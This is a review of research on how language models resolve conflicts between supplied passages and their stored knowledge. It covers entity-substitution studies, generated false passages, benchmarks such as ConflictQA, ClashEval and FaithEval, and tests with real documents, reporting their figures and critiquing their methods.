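Science questions with random replacements are close to a worst case for the judges. All three did better on PopQA, for example, where most questions are about people.

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the judges' stored knowledge. When they used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement reference, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. This makes it less likely that the errors come from a general failure to follow the grading instructions. They also conclude that the weakness persists in more capable judges, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, which doesn't fit that conclusion well.

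GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 48.7 points lower with random replacements than with the original references. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason first increased it to 66.2 points. In all 50 reasoning texts that the team inspected after such errors, the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

*Task Matters* avoids most of this problem by turning its free-text tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade by checking which option the model chose. But the options show the model possible answers it might not have produced unaided, so an experimenter who uses them in the conflict test should also use them when establishing the stored answer.

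## Conflicts made by replacing names in a passage

A simple way to create a conflict is to replace the correct answer in a supporting passage with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this method, called entity substitution, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. The models in this section, from T5 to GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest. The method is still in use. In 2026, Chen, Qian and colleagues gave Gemini altered passages, including some with swapped names.

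One of the examples from Longpre and colleagues asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven. In the passage, Saint Peter, the keeper of the keys to the kingdom, guards gates in the clouds. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the answer.** A name-recognition program labels "Saint Peter" as a person. Questions drop out if the answer is not a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. **Choose a replacement.** The program might pick the fashion designer Mary Quant, who is the answer to another question in the dataset.
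3. **Rewrite every mention.** "Mary Quant" replaces "Saint Peter" throughout the passage, and everything else stays the same.
4. **Ask the question again.** The supplied answer is now Mary Quant.

The researchers compared four rules for choosing the replacement. People then judged 80 to 100 items of each kind, checking whether the new name fit grammatically and marking the words that answered the question.

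| Rule | Source of the new name | Example | Grammatical | Marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | Same type, with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Same type, from the dataset's answers | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | Different type, from the dataset's answers | the United Nations | 16% | Not tested |
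| No change | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

### What T5 did with a false name

The main experiments used corpus substitution and T5, a Google model that reads a question with a passage and writes an answer. Longpre and colleagues trained one version on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, and another on NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. During training, they paired each question with the top passage from a search system. For testing, they used the dataset's own passage, before and after substitution. They counted only the questions that T5 answered correctly with the unaltered passage.

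The Natural Questions version rarely gave the supplied answer more than half of the time, and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The NewsQA version gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The memorization ratio, which leaves out all other responses, depended heavily on whether the model had practised the answer in training. These are the results for the Natural Questions version, before and after the researchers added substituted passages to its training data:

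| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy with unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9% |
| New, but the answer occurs in training | 27.1 → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2% |
| New, and the answer does not occur in training | 1.5 → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8% |

The extra training examples equaled 25% of the original set. Training on them nearly eliminated original answers and raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions, but lowered accuracy on the training questions by six points.

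The quality of the search system also mattered. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with lower-ranked passages and found that the ratio rose as fewer passages contained the answer. This makes sense, because a model trained with a passage that lacks the answer can only learn the answer by memorising it. Training with the dataset's own passages, which always contain the answer, kept the ratio low.

Larger models had higher ratios. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. RoBERTa, which can only select words from the passage, had a ratio near zero, but it gave some other answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA.

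### Up to a hundred passages at once

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, argued that a single passage is unrealistic because search-based systems usually read many. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which uses a T5 model to combine up to 100 retrieved passages, and replaced the answer in all of them. On Natural Questions, they obtained these results, shown with the earlier T5 figures that they quote:

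| Reader | Original answer | Supplied answer | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, one passage | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| FiD, trained and tested with 1 passage | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| FiD, trained with 100, tested with 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| FiD, trained and tested with 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

The third row suggests that the number of passages in training matters, not the number in the test. The retrieved text contained the answer 48.5% of the time with one passage per question and 88.7% of the time with 100, which fits the earlier finding about search quality. On the TriviaQA dataset, the ratio with 100 passages was 8.5%.

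About a third of FiD's responses on Natural Questions were neither the original nor the supplied answer, nearly the same share as for T5, so the low ratios do not mean that FiD almost always followed the passages. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such responses from T5 and found that 19 were names or phrases that did not appear in the passage. Another eight were the original or supplied answer in a different form, which the exact-match grading had missed.

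When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% of the time. They conclude that the model uses its stored knowledge to break ties between passages.

### Training a model to report both answers

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from the model's weights. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, both answers should be Ukraine when the passage is unaltered. When Brazil replaces Ukraine in the passage, the passage answer should be Brazil and the answer from the weights should still be Ukraine. When the passage is empty or unrelated, the passage answer should be "unanswerable" and the answer from the weights should still be Ukraine.

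The 11-billion-parameter model gave the passage's answer for 84.9% of 1,365 passages with replaced names, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on ordinary passages. The first model's two answers were identical in 18.5% of cases, but in 92.5% when its training left out the empty and unrelated passages.

However, the passage still affected the second answer, which was correct for 31.1% of questions with an empty passage and 44.7% with a substituted one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model was using hints in the altered text. The false name also sometimes appeared in the second answer, as when the model gave Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis in both answers.

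### Asking chat models to identify the conflict

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should point out a conflict and let the user choose between the answers. They had GPT-3.5 write about 50 words on each of 9,083 topics and treated the texts as the model's stored knowledge. In 3,080 texts, they replaced a detail that a program had recognised, such as a person's name or a date. In the other 6,003, where the program found no suitable detail, they replaced the topic itself with another from the same field.

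The first task was to say whether a text conflicted with what the model knew. Asked directly, GPT-3.5 detected 14.4% of the altered texts and almost never reported a conflict where there was none. Asking it to reason first raised detection to 63.9%. The second task was to say whether the conflict affected the answer to a particular question. The best general prompting method detected 47.4% of these conflicts, and about 90% of the conflicts it reported were real. The third task was to give both the answer from the model's own knowledge and the answer from the text. GPT-3.5 did this correctly for 3.1% of items with a simple prompt and 56.9% with the best one. GPT-4 reached 65.6%.

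Five annotators checked the conflicts and found that 96% of the items in the first task and 83.5% in the second were perfectly clear. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.51. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about a "chief scientist", where a new name might not contradict the old one because several people can hold that title. If the unclear items in the second task contain no real conflict, a perfect model would detect a conflict in only 83.5% of the items. GPT-3.5 scored so far below this limit that flawed items cannot explain most of its failures.

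### Conflicts without a stored answer

Longpre et al. and Chen et al. chose questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage. The model did not necessarily know these answers already, because it may have found them in the passage. In the DisentQA experiments, an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained to answer without passages got 27.7% of the questions right, while one trained with passages got 79.3%. The first model could therefore have correctly answered at most about 35% of the questions that the second got right.

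A model can easily follow the altered passage when it has no stored answer. Including such questions lowers the memorization ratio, so the ratio for real conflicts could be considerably higher than the published one. This is probably a large part of why the ratio was only 1.5% for answers that did not occur in T5's training questions. When Luo and colleagues reused items from older benchmarks, they first asked each model the question five times without the conflicting passage.

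### Clues to the original name

Clues to the original name that remain in the edited passage can also raise the ratio. The Saint Peter passage still says that the guard keeps the keys to the kingdom after Mary Quant replaces him. In the Ukraine passage, Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus. A model that answers "Ukraine" may have inferred it from this list of neighbours, even if it would not have produced the name without the passage.

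In DisentQA, substituted passages raised the accuracy of the supposedly stored answers by 13.6 points compared with empty passages. For questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, the gain was 5.3 points. The model had learned to look for the original answer when giving its second response, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary conflict test.

### Grammar and plausibility

Inserting a new name can also disrupt an answer without creating a conflict. Alias substitution tests for this by swapping names for the same person, such as Simon Peter and Saint Peter. T5 still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time after this change. In a sample of 40 of these answers, 40% were versions of the original name that the grading had missed, so the model's answer really changed on roughly one item in eleven.

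A model may also learn to recognise the edits. The two-answer T5 gave the right passage answer more often with substituted passages (84.9%) than with original ones (78.1%). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected the slightly unnatural text. High scores after training on substituted passages may therefore partly reflect an ability to detect edits, which wouldn't help with a well-written false document.

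Random replacements are often implausible even when they are grammatical. Chen and colleagues found that the procedure had replaced the name of the Lions' Thanksgiving opponent with "Heartbreak Hotel". *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024), which reuses the procedure, says that an accurate model should give the substituted name. That is reasonable if the user wants the answer given in the passage, but a user who wants to know which team the Lions played would be better served by a model that rejected the substituted name.

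When Longpre and colleagues made type swaps, replacing a date or number with the name of a person, place or organisation, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions with familiar answers. They note that this tendency may make models partly robust to obviously false information, but the memorization ratio counts it as excessive reliance on memory.

Plausibility may also explain why FiD tended to give the original answer when half of the passages had changed. For answers that did not occur in its training questions, its memorization ratio was 0.45% when every passage had changed but 62% when half had. The model seems to have stored almost no answers to these questions, so it may have given the original name because that name fitted the passages better.

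Chen and colleagues tested more plausible replacements on 448 questions, using answers that are correct under another reading of the question. With half of the passages changed, the ratio was 65%, compared with 68% for random names on the same questions. This result gives little support to the plausibility explanation, but the test was imperfect because some replacements had a different form, such as "76th season" instead of 1995.

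A model may also give the supplied answer without having understood the passage. In another test, Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won" to "the 1995 Bills did not win". When they negated every sentence containing the answer in the 100 passages, FiD still gave that answer for 71% of the questions. It may often have been copying a name or date of the right type.

### Comparing real and imaginary entities

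Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, use invented entities to separate reading problems from the effects of stored knowledge. They took 50 questions that ChatGPT answered correctly without a passage and wrote three versions of each:

| Version | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
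| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

A model cannot have a stored fact about the Zogloxians, so a wrong answer to the third version suggests a problem with reading or following the instructions. If the model answers the third version correctly but not the second, its stored knowledge probably caused the error. Each passage is a single sentence, so it contains few clues to the original answer. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write supporting text to make the false passage coherent.

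All the models did almost perfectly on the imaginary version. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70% on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, as did GPT-4 with one of two wordings of the instructions. Llama 2 and Mixtral were practically unaffected, as was GPT-4 with the other wording.

Basmov and colleagues found that 93% of the errors on contradicting passages were abstentions and only 7% were stored answers. A memorization ratio leaves out abstentions, so it would miss nearly all of these errors. A model that made 30 errors on 100 items in these proportions would have a ratio of about 3%.

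The imaginary versions also showed that some good scores were misleading. Basmov and colleagues changed the passages into hypothetical statements, such as "the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", which do not answer the question. All the models often answered as if these statements were facts. Most abstained more often, and so scored better, when the statement contradicted their stored knowledge. But they scored lower on the imaginary version, which suggests they were reacting to the conflict and had not understood the word "might".

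The comparison covers only fifty questions. Basmov and colleagues selected them using ChatGPT's answers alone, so some passages may not have contradicted what Llama 2 or Mixtral had stored. It also cannot show whether an abstention was reasonable. For example, one passage stated that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark. Abstaining was an error because the prompts told the models to answer from the text, but a person who knew about the euro might also have hesitated.

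## Conflicts written as coherent false passages

Replacing a name in a passage can leave details that still describe the original. Researchers can avoid this by having a language model write a new passage that supports the false answer throughout. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a large conflict test this way in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, and three benchmarks from 2024 developed related designs. All four tested models from before 2025, so their scores are outdated, but other researchers still use the designs and data.

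### How Xie and colleagues built their conflicts

The questions came from PopQA (14,267 questions based on Wikidata facts) and StrategyQA (2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). Xie and colleagues repeated the following procedure for each of eight models:

1. **Ask without a passage.** The model gives its answer and a paragraph of background that supports it. Questions on which it abstains drop out. Wrong answers stay in, because they also come from the weights.
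2. **Choose a contrary answer.** If the stored answer is right, the contrary answer is a name from another fact of the same kind. If it is wrong, the contrary answer is the correct one. For StrategyQA, true becomes false and vice versa.
3. **Write a passage.** ChatGPT receives the contrary claim and writes a short piece of evidence for it. The instructions let it invent content but ask it to be as realistic as possible.
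4. **Check the support.** A natural language inference model must find that the background entails the stored answer and that the new passage entails the contrary one. On 200 examples checked by hand, this model was right 99% of the time.
5. **Check the stored answer.** The model reads its own background paragraph and answers again. If the answer changes, the question drops out.

ChatGPT answered Paris when asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France. A false passage supports a different answer, Néma, which is a town in Mauritania. The passage cites the French government's website, places the royal palace and the seat of government in Néma, and mentions the city's museums and galleries.

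This left 7,947 PopQA questions for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna 33B, an open model. Xie and colleagues released the data as ConflictQA in *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, with a separate file for each model. The files contain the stored answers of models from 2023, so anyone testing a newer model with them must first establish that model's own answers, as Luo and colleagues did.

The fifth step is weaker evidence of a firm stored answer than Xie and colleagues take it to be. Their models followed almost any passage when it was the only evidence, even one that contradicted their stored answer, so a model would usually repeat the answer in its own background paragraph whether or not that answer was firm. Asking the question in different words, without a passage, would have been a better test.

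### Evidence on one side and on both

In the conflict test, the model chose between the stored answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". Xie and colleagues report that a single contrary passage usually won, but they show those results only in a chart. They give exact figures for larger sets of passages. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA, where "for" and "against" refer to the stored answer:

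| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
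| Vicuna 7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

The models rarely kept the stored answer when all the evidence contradicted it, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the information "and your knowledge". They gave the stored answer far more often when there was evidence on both sides, although that prompt did not include those words. The change in the prompt therefore cannot explain the increase.

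Xie and colleagues call this increase confirmation bias, because the models seem to favour evidence that agrees with their stored answers. Part of the increase can be explained without such a bias, since the prompt now supported a second answer. When the prompt contained one passage supporting each answer, six models chose the stored answer more than half of the time, but ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B chose the contrary answer more often.

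The unequal columns can also be used to check whether a model prefers its stored answer. If a model only counted passages, its ratios for "1 for, 2 against" and "2 for, 1 against" would add up to 100%. They add up to 141% for GPT-4 and 137% for Vicuna 33B, but only 116% for ChatGPT and 95% for Llama 2 70B, so the preference was strong in some models and absent in others. This check is rough, because some of the extra passages came from Wikipedia and may have been more convincing than the generated ones.

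Some results also depended on the order of the passages. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. PaLM 2's rose from 38.6% to 72.2%. For these two models, the position of a passage mattered more than whether it agreed with the stored answer. ChatGPT's ratio changed by less than seven percentage points and GPT-4's by less than two.

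Even a consistent preference for the stored answer would not always be a fault, because a model with good reason to trust that answer should keep it when two passages are equally convincing. The published ratios combine right and wrong stored answers, so they do not show how often the preference led to a mistake. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) also found that models tend to follow the majority of the evidence and to favor evidence that matches their memory.

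### Why edited passages met more resistance

Longpre and colleagues found that T5 often failed to answer with a name that had been substituted into a passage. To compare this method with newly written passages on the same models, Xie and colleagues also replaced names in the models' own background paragraphs. In one example, ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. when given an edited passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, kept their stored answers much more often with the edited passages than with the newly written ones. The type of passage therefore matters, and newer models alone do not explain the difference between the two studies.

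Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. An edited passage still contains clues to the original name, whereas a written one can give new reasons for the contrary answer. The contrary answers also differed. The edited passages used random names of the same type, while the written ones used the correct answer whenever the model had been wrong. ChatGPT got 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrong and 44.6% right before the checks, so many of the written passages may have been true, and a model may easily accept a correct answer it had failed to recall.

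One experiment did test the effect of the supporting detail. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage on each side, then cut one of them down to its bare answer:

| Evidence | Stored answer | Contrary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two full passages | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Supporting passage cut to its answer | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Contrary passage cut to its answer | 79.9% | 18.8% |

The contrary answer was competitive with a full passage only when it included its explanation, while the stored answer was competitive without one. This result is weak evidence about how models treat a bare contrary answer on its own. Llama 2 and Mixtral almost always followed the single-sentence passages that Basmov and colleagues used, which contained no explanation. A short false statement may be enough to sway a model when nothing in the prompt points to another answer.

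An experimenter could separate these factors by adding a clue about the original name to a written passage, or by removing such clues from an edited one. Xie and colleagues did neither. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the gap between the two studies to the quality of the evidence, but it seems to misquote one of them. It reports that T5 gave the stored answer 47% of the time, but in the figures that Chen, Zhang and Choi quote, 47% is how often T5 gave the supplied answer.

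Xie and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a passage contradicting it. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the claim went against common sense, or the question gave away the answer. Two of the claims were that snow is black and that EuroBasket 1953 included a cycling competition.

### ConflictBank: errors, later dates and shared names

A passage may contradict a model's stored answer because it is wrong, because it describes another time, or because it is about something else with the same name. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built all three kinds of passage for *ConflictBank*. They changed facts from Wikidata and had Llama 3 70B write passages supporting the changed versions in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. The benchmark has about 7.5 million claims paired with passages, and 553,000 questions.

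| Kind of conflict | Change to the fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A different answer | Varnholt Optics has its headquarters in Salzburg |
| Change over time | A different answer and a future date | Elon Musk is chief executive of Google in 2035 |
| Shift of meaning | A different answer and a new description of the subject | Another man called Elon Musk studied at Carnegie Mellon |

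They tested 12 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on questions that each model answered correctly both with and without a supporting passage. When the models saw only a contradicting passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%. For Llama 2 70B, the ratio was 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for changes over time and 3.73% for shifts of meaning. (The paper's text assigns these figures to the two-passage test, but they fit only the single-passage test.) When the models saw one supporting and one contradicting passage, all the ratios were above 50%, in line with the main finding of Xie and colleagues.

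Su and colleagues conclude that subtle conflicts confuse models more than plain factual errors. But the second and third kinds of passage need not contradict anything the model has stored. Musk could run Tesla now and Google in 2035. A model that answers from a passage about 2035 may have assumed the question was about that year, which is reasonable if the prompt contains nothing else.

The benchmark's largest effect supports this reading. When Su and colleagues added the year or the description of the subject to the question, Llama 3 70B's memorization ratio in the two-passage test fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. They attribute this to the model trusting detailed text more. A simpler explanation is that the model interpreted the question correctly, since the new question was about 2035, or about the second Elon Musk, and only the supplied answer fitted it.

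Larger models kept their stored answers less often in the two-passage test. In the Llama 2 family, the average ratio fell by 5.12 points from 7 to 13 billion weights and by another 6.37 points at 70 billion. But when Xie and colleagues gave models one passage on each side, both Llama 2 models had the same ratio, 58.4%.

ConflictBank is also large enough to use as training data. Su and colleagues trained several models further on mixtures of original and contradictory text. When a third of the text was contradictory, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% for a Llama model and 37.6% for Mistral 7B, compared with training on original text alone. A correct passage in the prompt restored their performance. Contradictory training text can therefore weaken stored answers, but Su and colleagues did not test whether it also makes answers vary more with the wording of the question.

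### ClashEval: from small errors to absurd ones

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied the size of the error. They collected real documents on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, and had GPT-4o write over 1,200 questions about them. They then changed the answer in each document by a set amount. They multiplied numerical answers by between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. The name Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene (a slight change), Bilgorn Grevalle (a significant one) or Blob Lawnface (a comical one).

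This method edits real documents, so clues to the original answer may remain, although GPT-4o rewrote the altered excerpts about drugs and news. The models answered each question in free text, with and without the document. Wu and colleagues report separate results for cases in which only the stored answer was right and cases in which only the document was:

| Model | Only stored answer right: kept it | Only stored answer right: followed document | Only stored answer right: neither | Only document right: followed it |
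|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Testing with both correct and false documents shows whether a model rejects false documents in particular or documents in general. Claude Opus rejected false documents far more often than GPT-4o did, but the two models accepted correct ones at almost the same rate.

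The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half of the 60.8% in the table. The ratio is the same for every model, apart from rounding, apparently because the context bias counts errors over an equal mix of the two kinds of case. A model that always followed the document would be right on 50% of that mix. GPT-4o was right on 61.5% and Claude Opus on 74.3%.

All of these rates depend on how large the test's errors were, because models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the original. In one example, the original document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, while GPT-4o's stored answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o gave the document's answer when it was 30 mg or had been changed to 45 mg, but gave its stored answer when the document's dose had been changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg. A benchmark with more tenfold errors would therefore have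 produced lower context-following rates for the same models.

The same multiplier can be more noticeable for one kind of fact than another. GPT-4o rejected the tenfold dose of olanzapine but accepted a tenfold error in a speed-skating record. Larger changes to names are also more obvious. A model might reject "Blob Lawnface" because it looks like a joke, even if it has no firm stored answer.

Models also followed the document less often when they had given their stored answer a higher probability. When that probability was 10 points higher, they followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. The evidence that error size has an effect is stronger, because Wu and colleagues changed the error while keeping the question the same. They only observed the model's confidence, and questions that a model answers confidently may differ in other ways too.

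This confidence can help a program choose between the two answers. Wu and colleagues ranked each answer's probability among other answers of the same kind (given with or without a document) and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the equal mix rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of all cases in which it wrongly kept its stored answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

### FaithEval: passages that deny common knowledge

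*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with passages that contradict facts almost everyone knows. These counterfactual items are one of three groups in the benchmark and make up about 1,000 of its 4,900 items. They use school-level, multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as wood being magnetic.

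The prompt required the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the benchmark counts the false answer as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the items, so the passages were clear enough to answer from. Adding a little randomness to the models' decoding raised their scores slightly but left most of the gap.

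The other 52.5% of GPT-4o's responses may include refusals and other wrong options as well as stored answers.

GPT-4o followed the false document more often in ClashEval than in FaithEval, even though ClashEval's ordinary prompt did not tell it to ignore its own knowledge. The two trends in ClashEval probably explain the difference. School science facts are well known, and the claims in FaithEval are far from the truth, so a model should be harder to sway. Xie and colleagues likewise found several cases in which a model kept its own answer when the passage went against common sense.

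### Written passages compared with real documents

Generated passages often state their answer more directly than real documents do. ChatGPT wrote each passage to support a claim, and the entailment check then removed passages that did not support it clearly enough. For Vicuna 33B, this check removed half of the PopQA questions that had passed the earlier steps. A generated passage might state that Varnholt Optics has its headquarters in Salzburg and cite an official register, while a real article might only mention a meeting at the firm's Salzburg office. Rates measured with generated passages may therefore be too high for documents that mention a fact only in passing, since ChatGPT's answers changed so much when Xie and colleagues removed the explanation from one side.

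The results may also depend on which model wrote each passage. In the two-sided tests by Xie and colleagues, each model wrote the passage supporting its stored answer, but ChatGPT wrote the contrary one. A model that favours text in its own style would therefore seem to favour its stored answer. ChatGPT, which wrote both of its passages, had the lowest ratio with one passage on each side. The two Vicuna models, which were trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, had the next lowest. This pattern fits the style explanation, but eight models are too few to establish it.

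Xie and colleagues checked in a pilot study that models were equally receptive to passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both of these models come from OpenAI, so the check does not rule out a preference for text from the same developer. ConflictBank provides better evidence because Llama 3 70B wrote the passages on both sides. The Gemma and Qwen models still chose the stored answer more than half the time, which a preference for their own writing cannot explain.

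False answers also vary in plausibility within a benchmark. In one ConflictQA passage, Néma is the capital of France. In another, the video game composer Yasunori Mitsuda wrote the music for Vivaldi's opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, supposedly commissioned by the director of a 2019 production at La Scala, a detail that makes the claim less absurd. An average over such items depends on how many implausible answers the random choice of names produced.

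ConflictQA, ConflictBank and FaithEval's counterfactual items all use multiple-choice questions. The options can cue a model's stored answer, which may make the model give that answer more often than it would in free text. They also leave little room for a response such as "the passage says Néma, but the capital is Paris". ConflictBank compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so it cannot record such a response.

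### The same answer as a success or a failure

Suppose a model has learned that wood is not magnetic and still gives that answer after reading a passage to the contrary. FaithEval counts this as an error, but ClashEval would count it as correct because the passage is wrong. A model trained to follow every passage would therefore improve on FaithEval's counterfactual items and get worse at rejecting false documents in ClashEval. Su and colleagues use both standards in one paper. They describe models that follow a contradicting passage as "easily deceived by disinformation", but later treat following such passages more often as an improvement in faithfulness.

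Each standard suits a different instruction. FaithEval tells the model to use only the passage, so an answer from memory violates that instruction. ClashEval's ordinary prompt tells it to use the retrieved text to answer the question, which leaves more room for judgement.

Later evaluations have mostly kept FaithEval's standard. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, requires the model to follow the counterfactual passage strictly. *HalluLens* (2025) treats falling back on common knowledge as a failure of faithfulness, but notes that the task is particularly demanding because developers also train models to be factually accurate. *GRACE* (2026) similarly marks any step in a model's reasoning that contradicts the supplied text as unfaithful. *Thomson* (2026) leaves out the counterfactual items and uses FaithEval's other two groups, in which the context lacks the answer or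 contradicts itself. These items are easier to defend as a test of reliability because a good response admits that the answer is missing or points out the contradiction.

### Evidence from later models

Some evidence suggests that plausible false passages still affect newer models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites Sun and colleagues (2025) as reporting that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradicting passage. This figure is second-hand and comes from a different test, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.2 is more or less easily misled than the models of 2023.

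## Conflicts found in real documents

Researchers can look for conflicts in existing text instead of writing or editing passages. They compare a model's stored answer with a real passage and keep the question if the two disagree. In the first tests of this kind, the passage is right and the model is wrong, whereas most synthetic tests pair a correct stored answer with a passage that gives a false one.

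### Passages that correct the model

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used six datasets that pair each question with a passage containing the answer. They repeated three steps for each model:

1. **Ask without the passage.** The model gives its stored answer.
2. **Keep the conflicts.** A program that compares answers by meaning removes the questions that the model got right. A natural language inference model then removes answers that the passage entails, such as those that are true but too broad.
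3. **Ask with the passage.** The model either gives the correct answer, keeps its stored answer, or changes to another wrong answer.

In one example, the stored answer to which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873 was malaria, and the passage says cholera. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Dataset | Questions with a conflict | Corrected | Kept stored answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
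| SearchQA | 28% | 61.5% | 2.2% | 36.3% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 79.3% | 3.4% | 17.3% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79.6% | 1.4% | 19.0% |
| SQuAD | 67% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 79.6% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| NewsQA | 82% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Mixtral 8x7B, a stronger model, had fewer conflicts (14% to 78%) and kept its stored answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of them.

The first column mainly reflects how many questions the model got wrong on its own. It does not estimate how often a search tool would contradict a model, because some questions make little sense without their passage. One asks who performed at "this year's halftime show", and another asks which radio station will broadcast "the game". To answer these, the model has to guess which year or game is meant, so it is not simply recalling a stored fact.

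Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore conflicting documents is not a significant problem in practice. They contrast their results with those of Longpre and colleagues, who found higher rates of this behavior in T5 with altered passages. But the two studies differ in more than how realistic the passages were. All the stored answers in Kortukov and colleagues' test were wrong, so the models may have held many of them weakly. The example prompt also told the model to extract its answer directly from the context.

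The low rate of kept answers doesn't include cases where the model changed to another wrong answer, which would mislead a user just as much. Llama 2 7B did this 21% of the time on average, more often than it kept its original answer.

### When the passage mentions the old answer

The models kept their stored answer more often when the passage happened to mention it. In one case, the stored answer to the halftime question was Beyoncé, and the passage says that Coldplay headlined the show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama 2 7B, the stored answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all conflicting passages, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept it. The model was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep its answer when the passage contained it. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

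Misreading could produce part of the same pattern. If a model picks the wrong name from a passage and that name matches its stored answer, the result is counted as the model keeping its stored answer.

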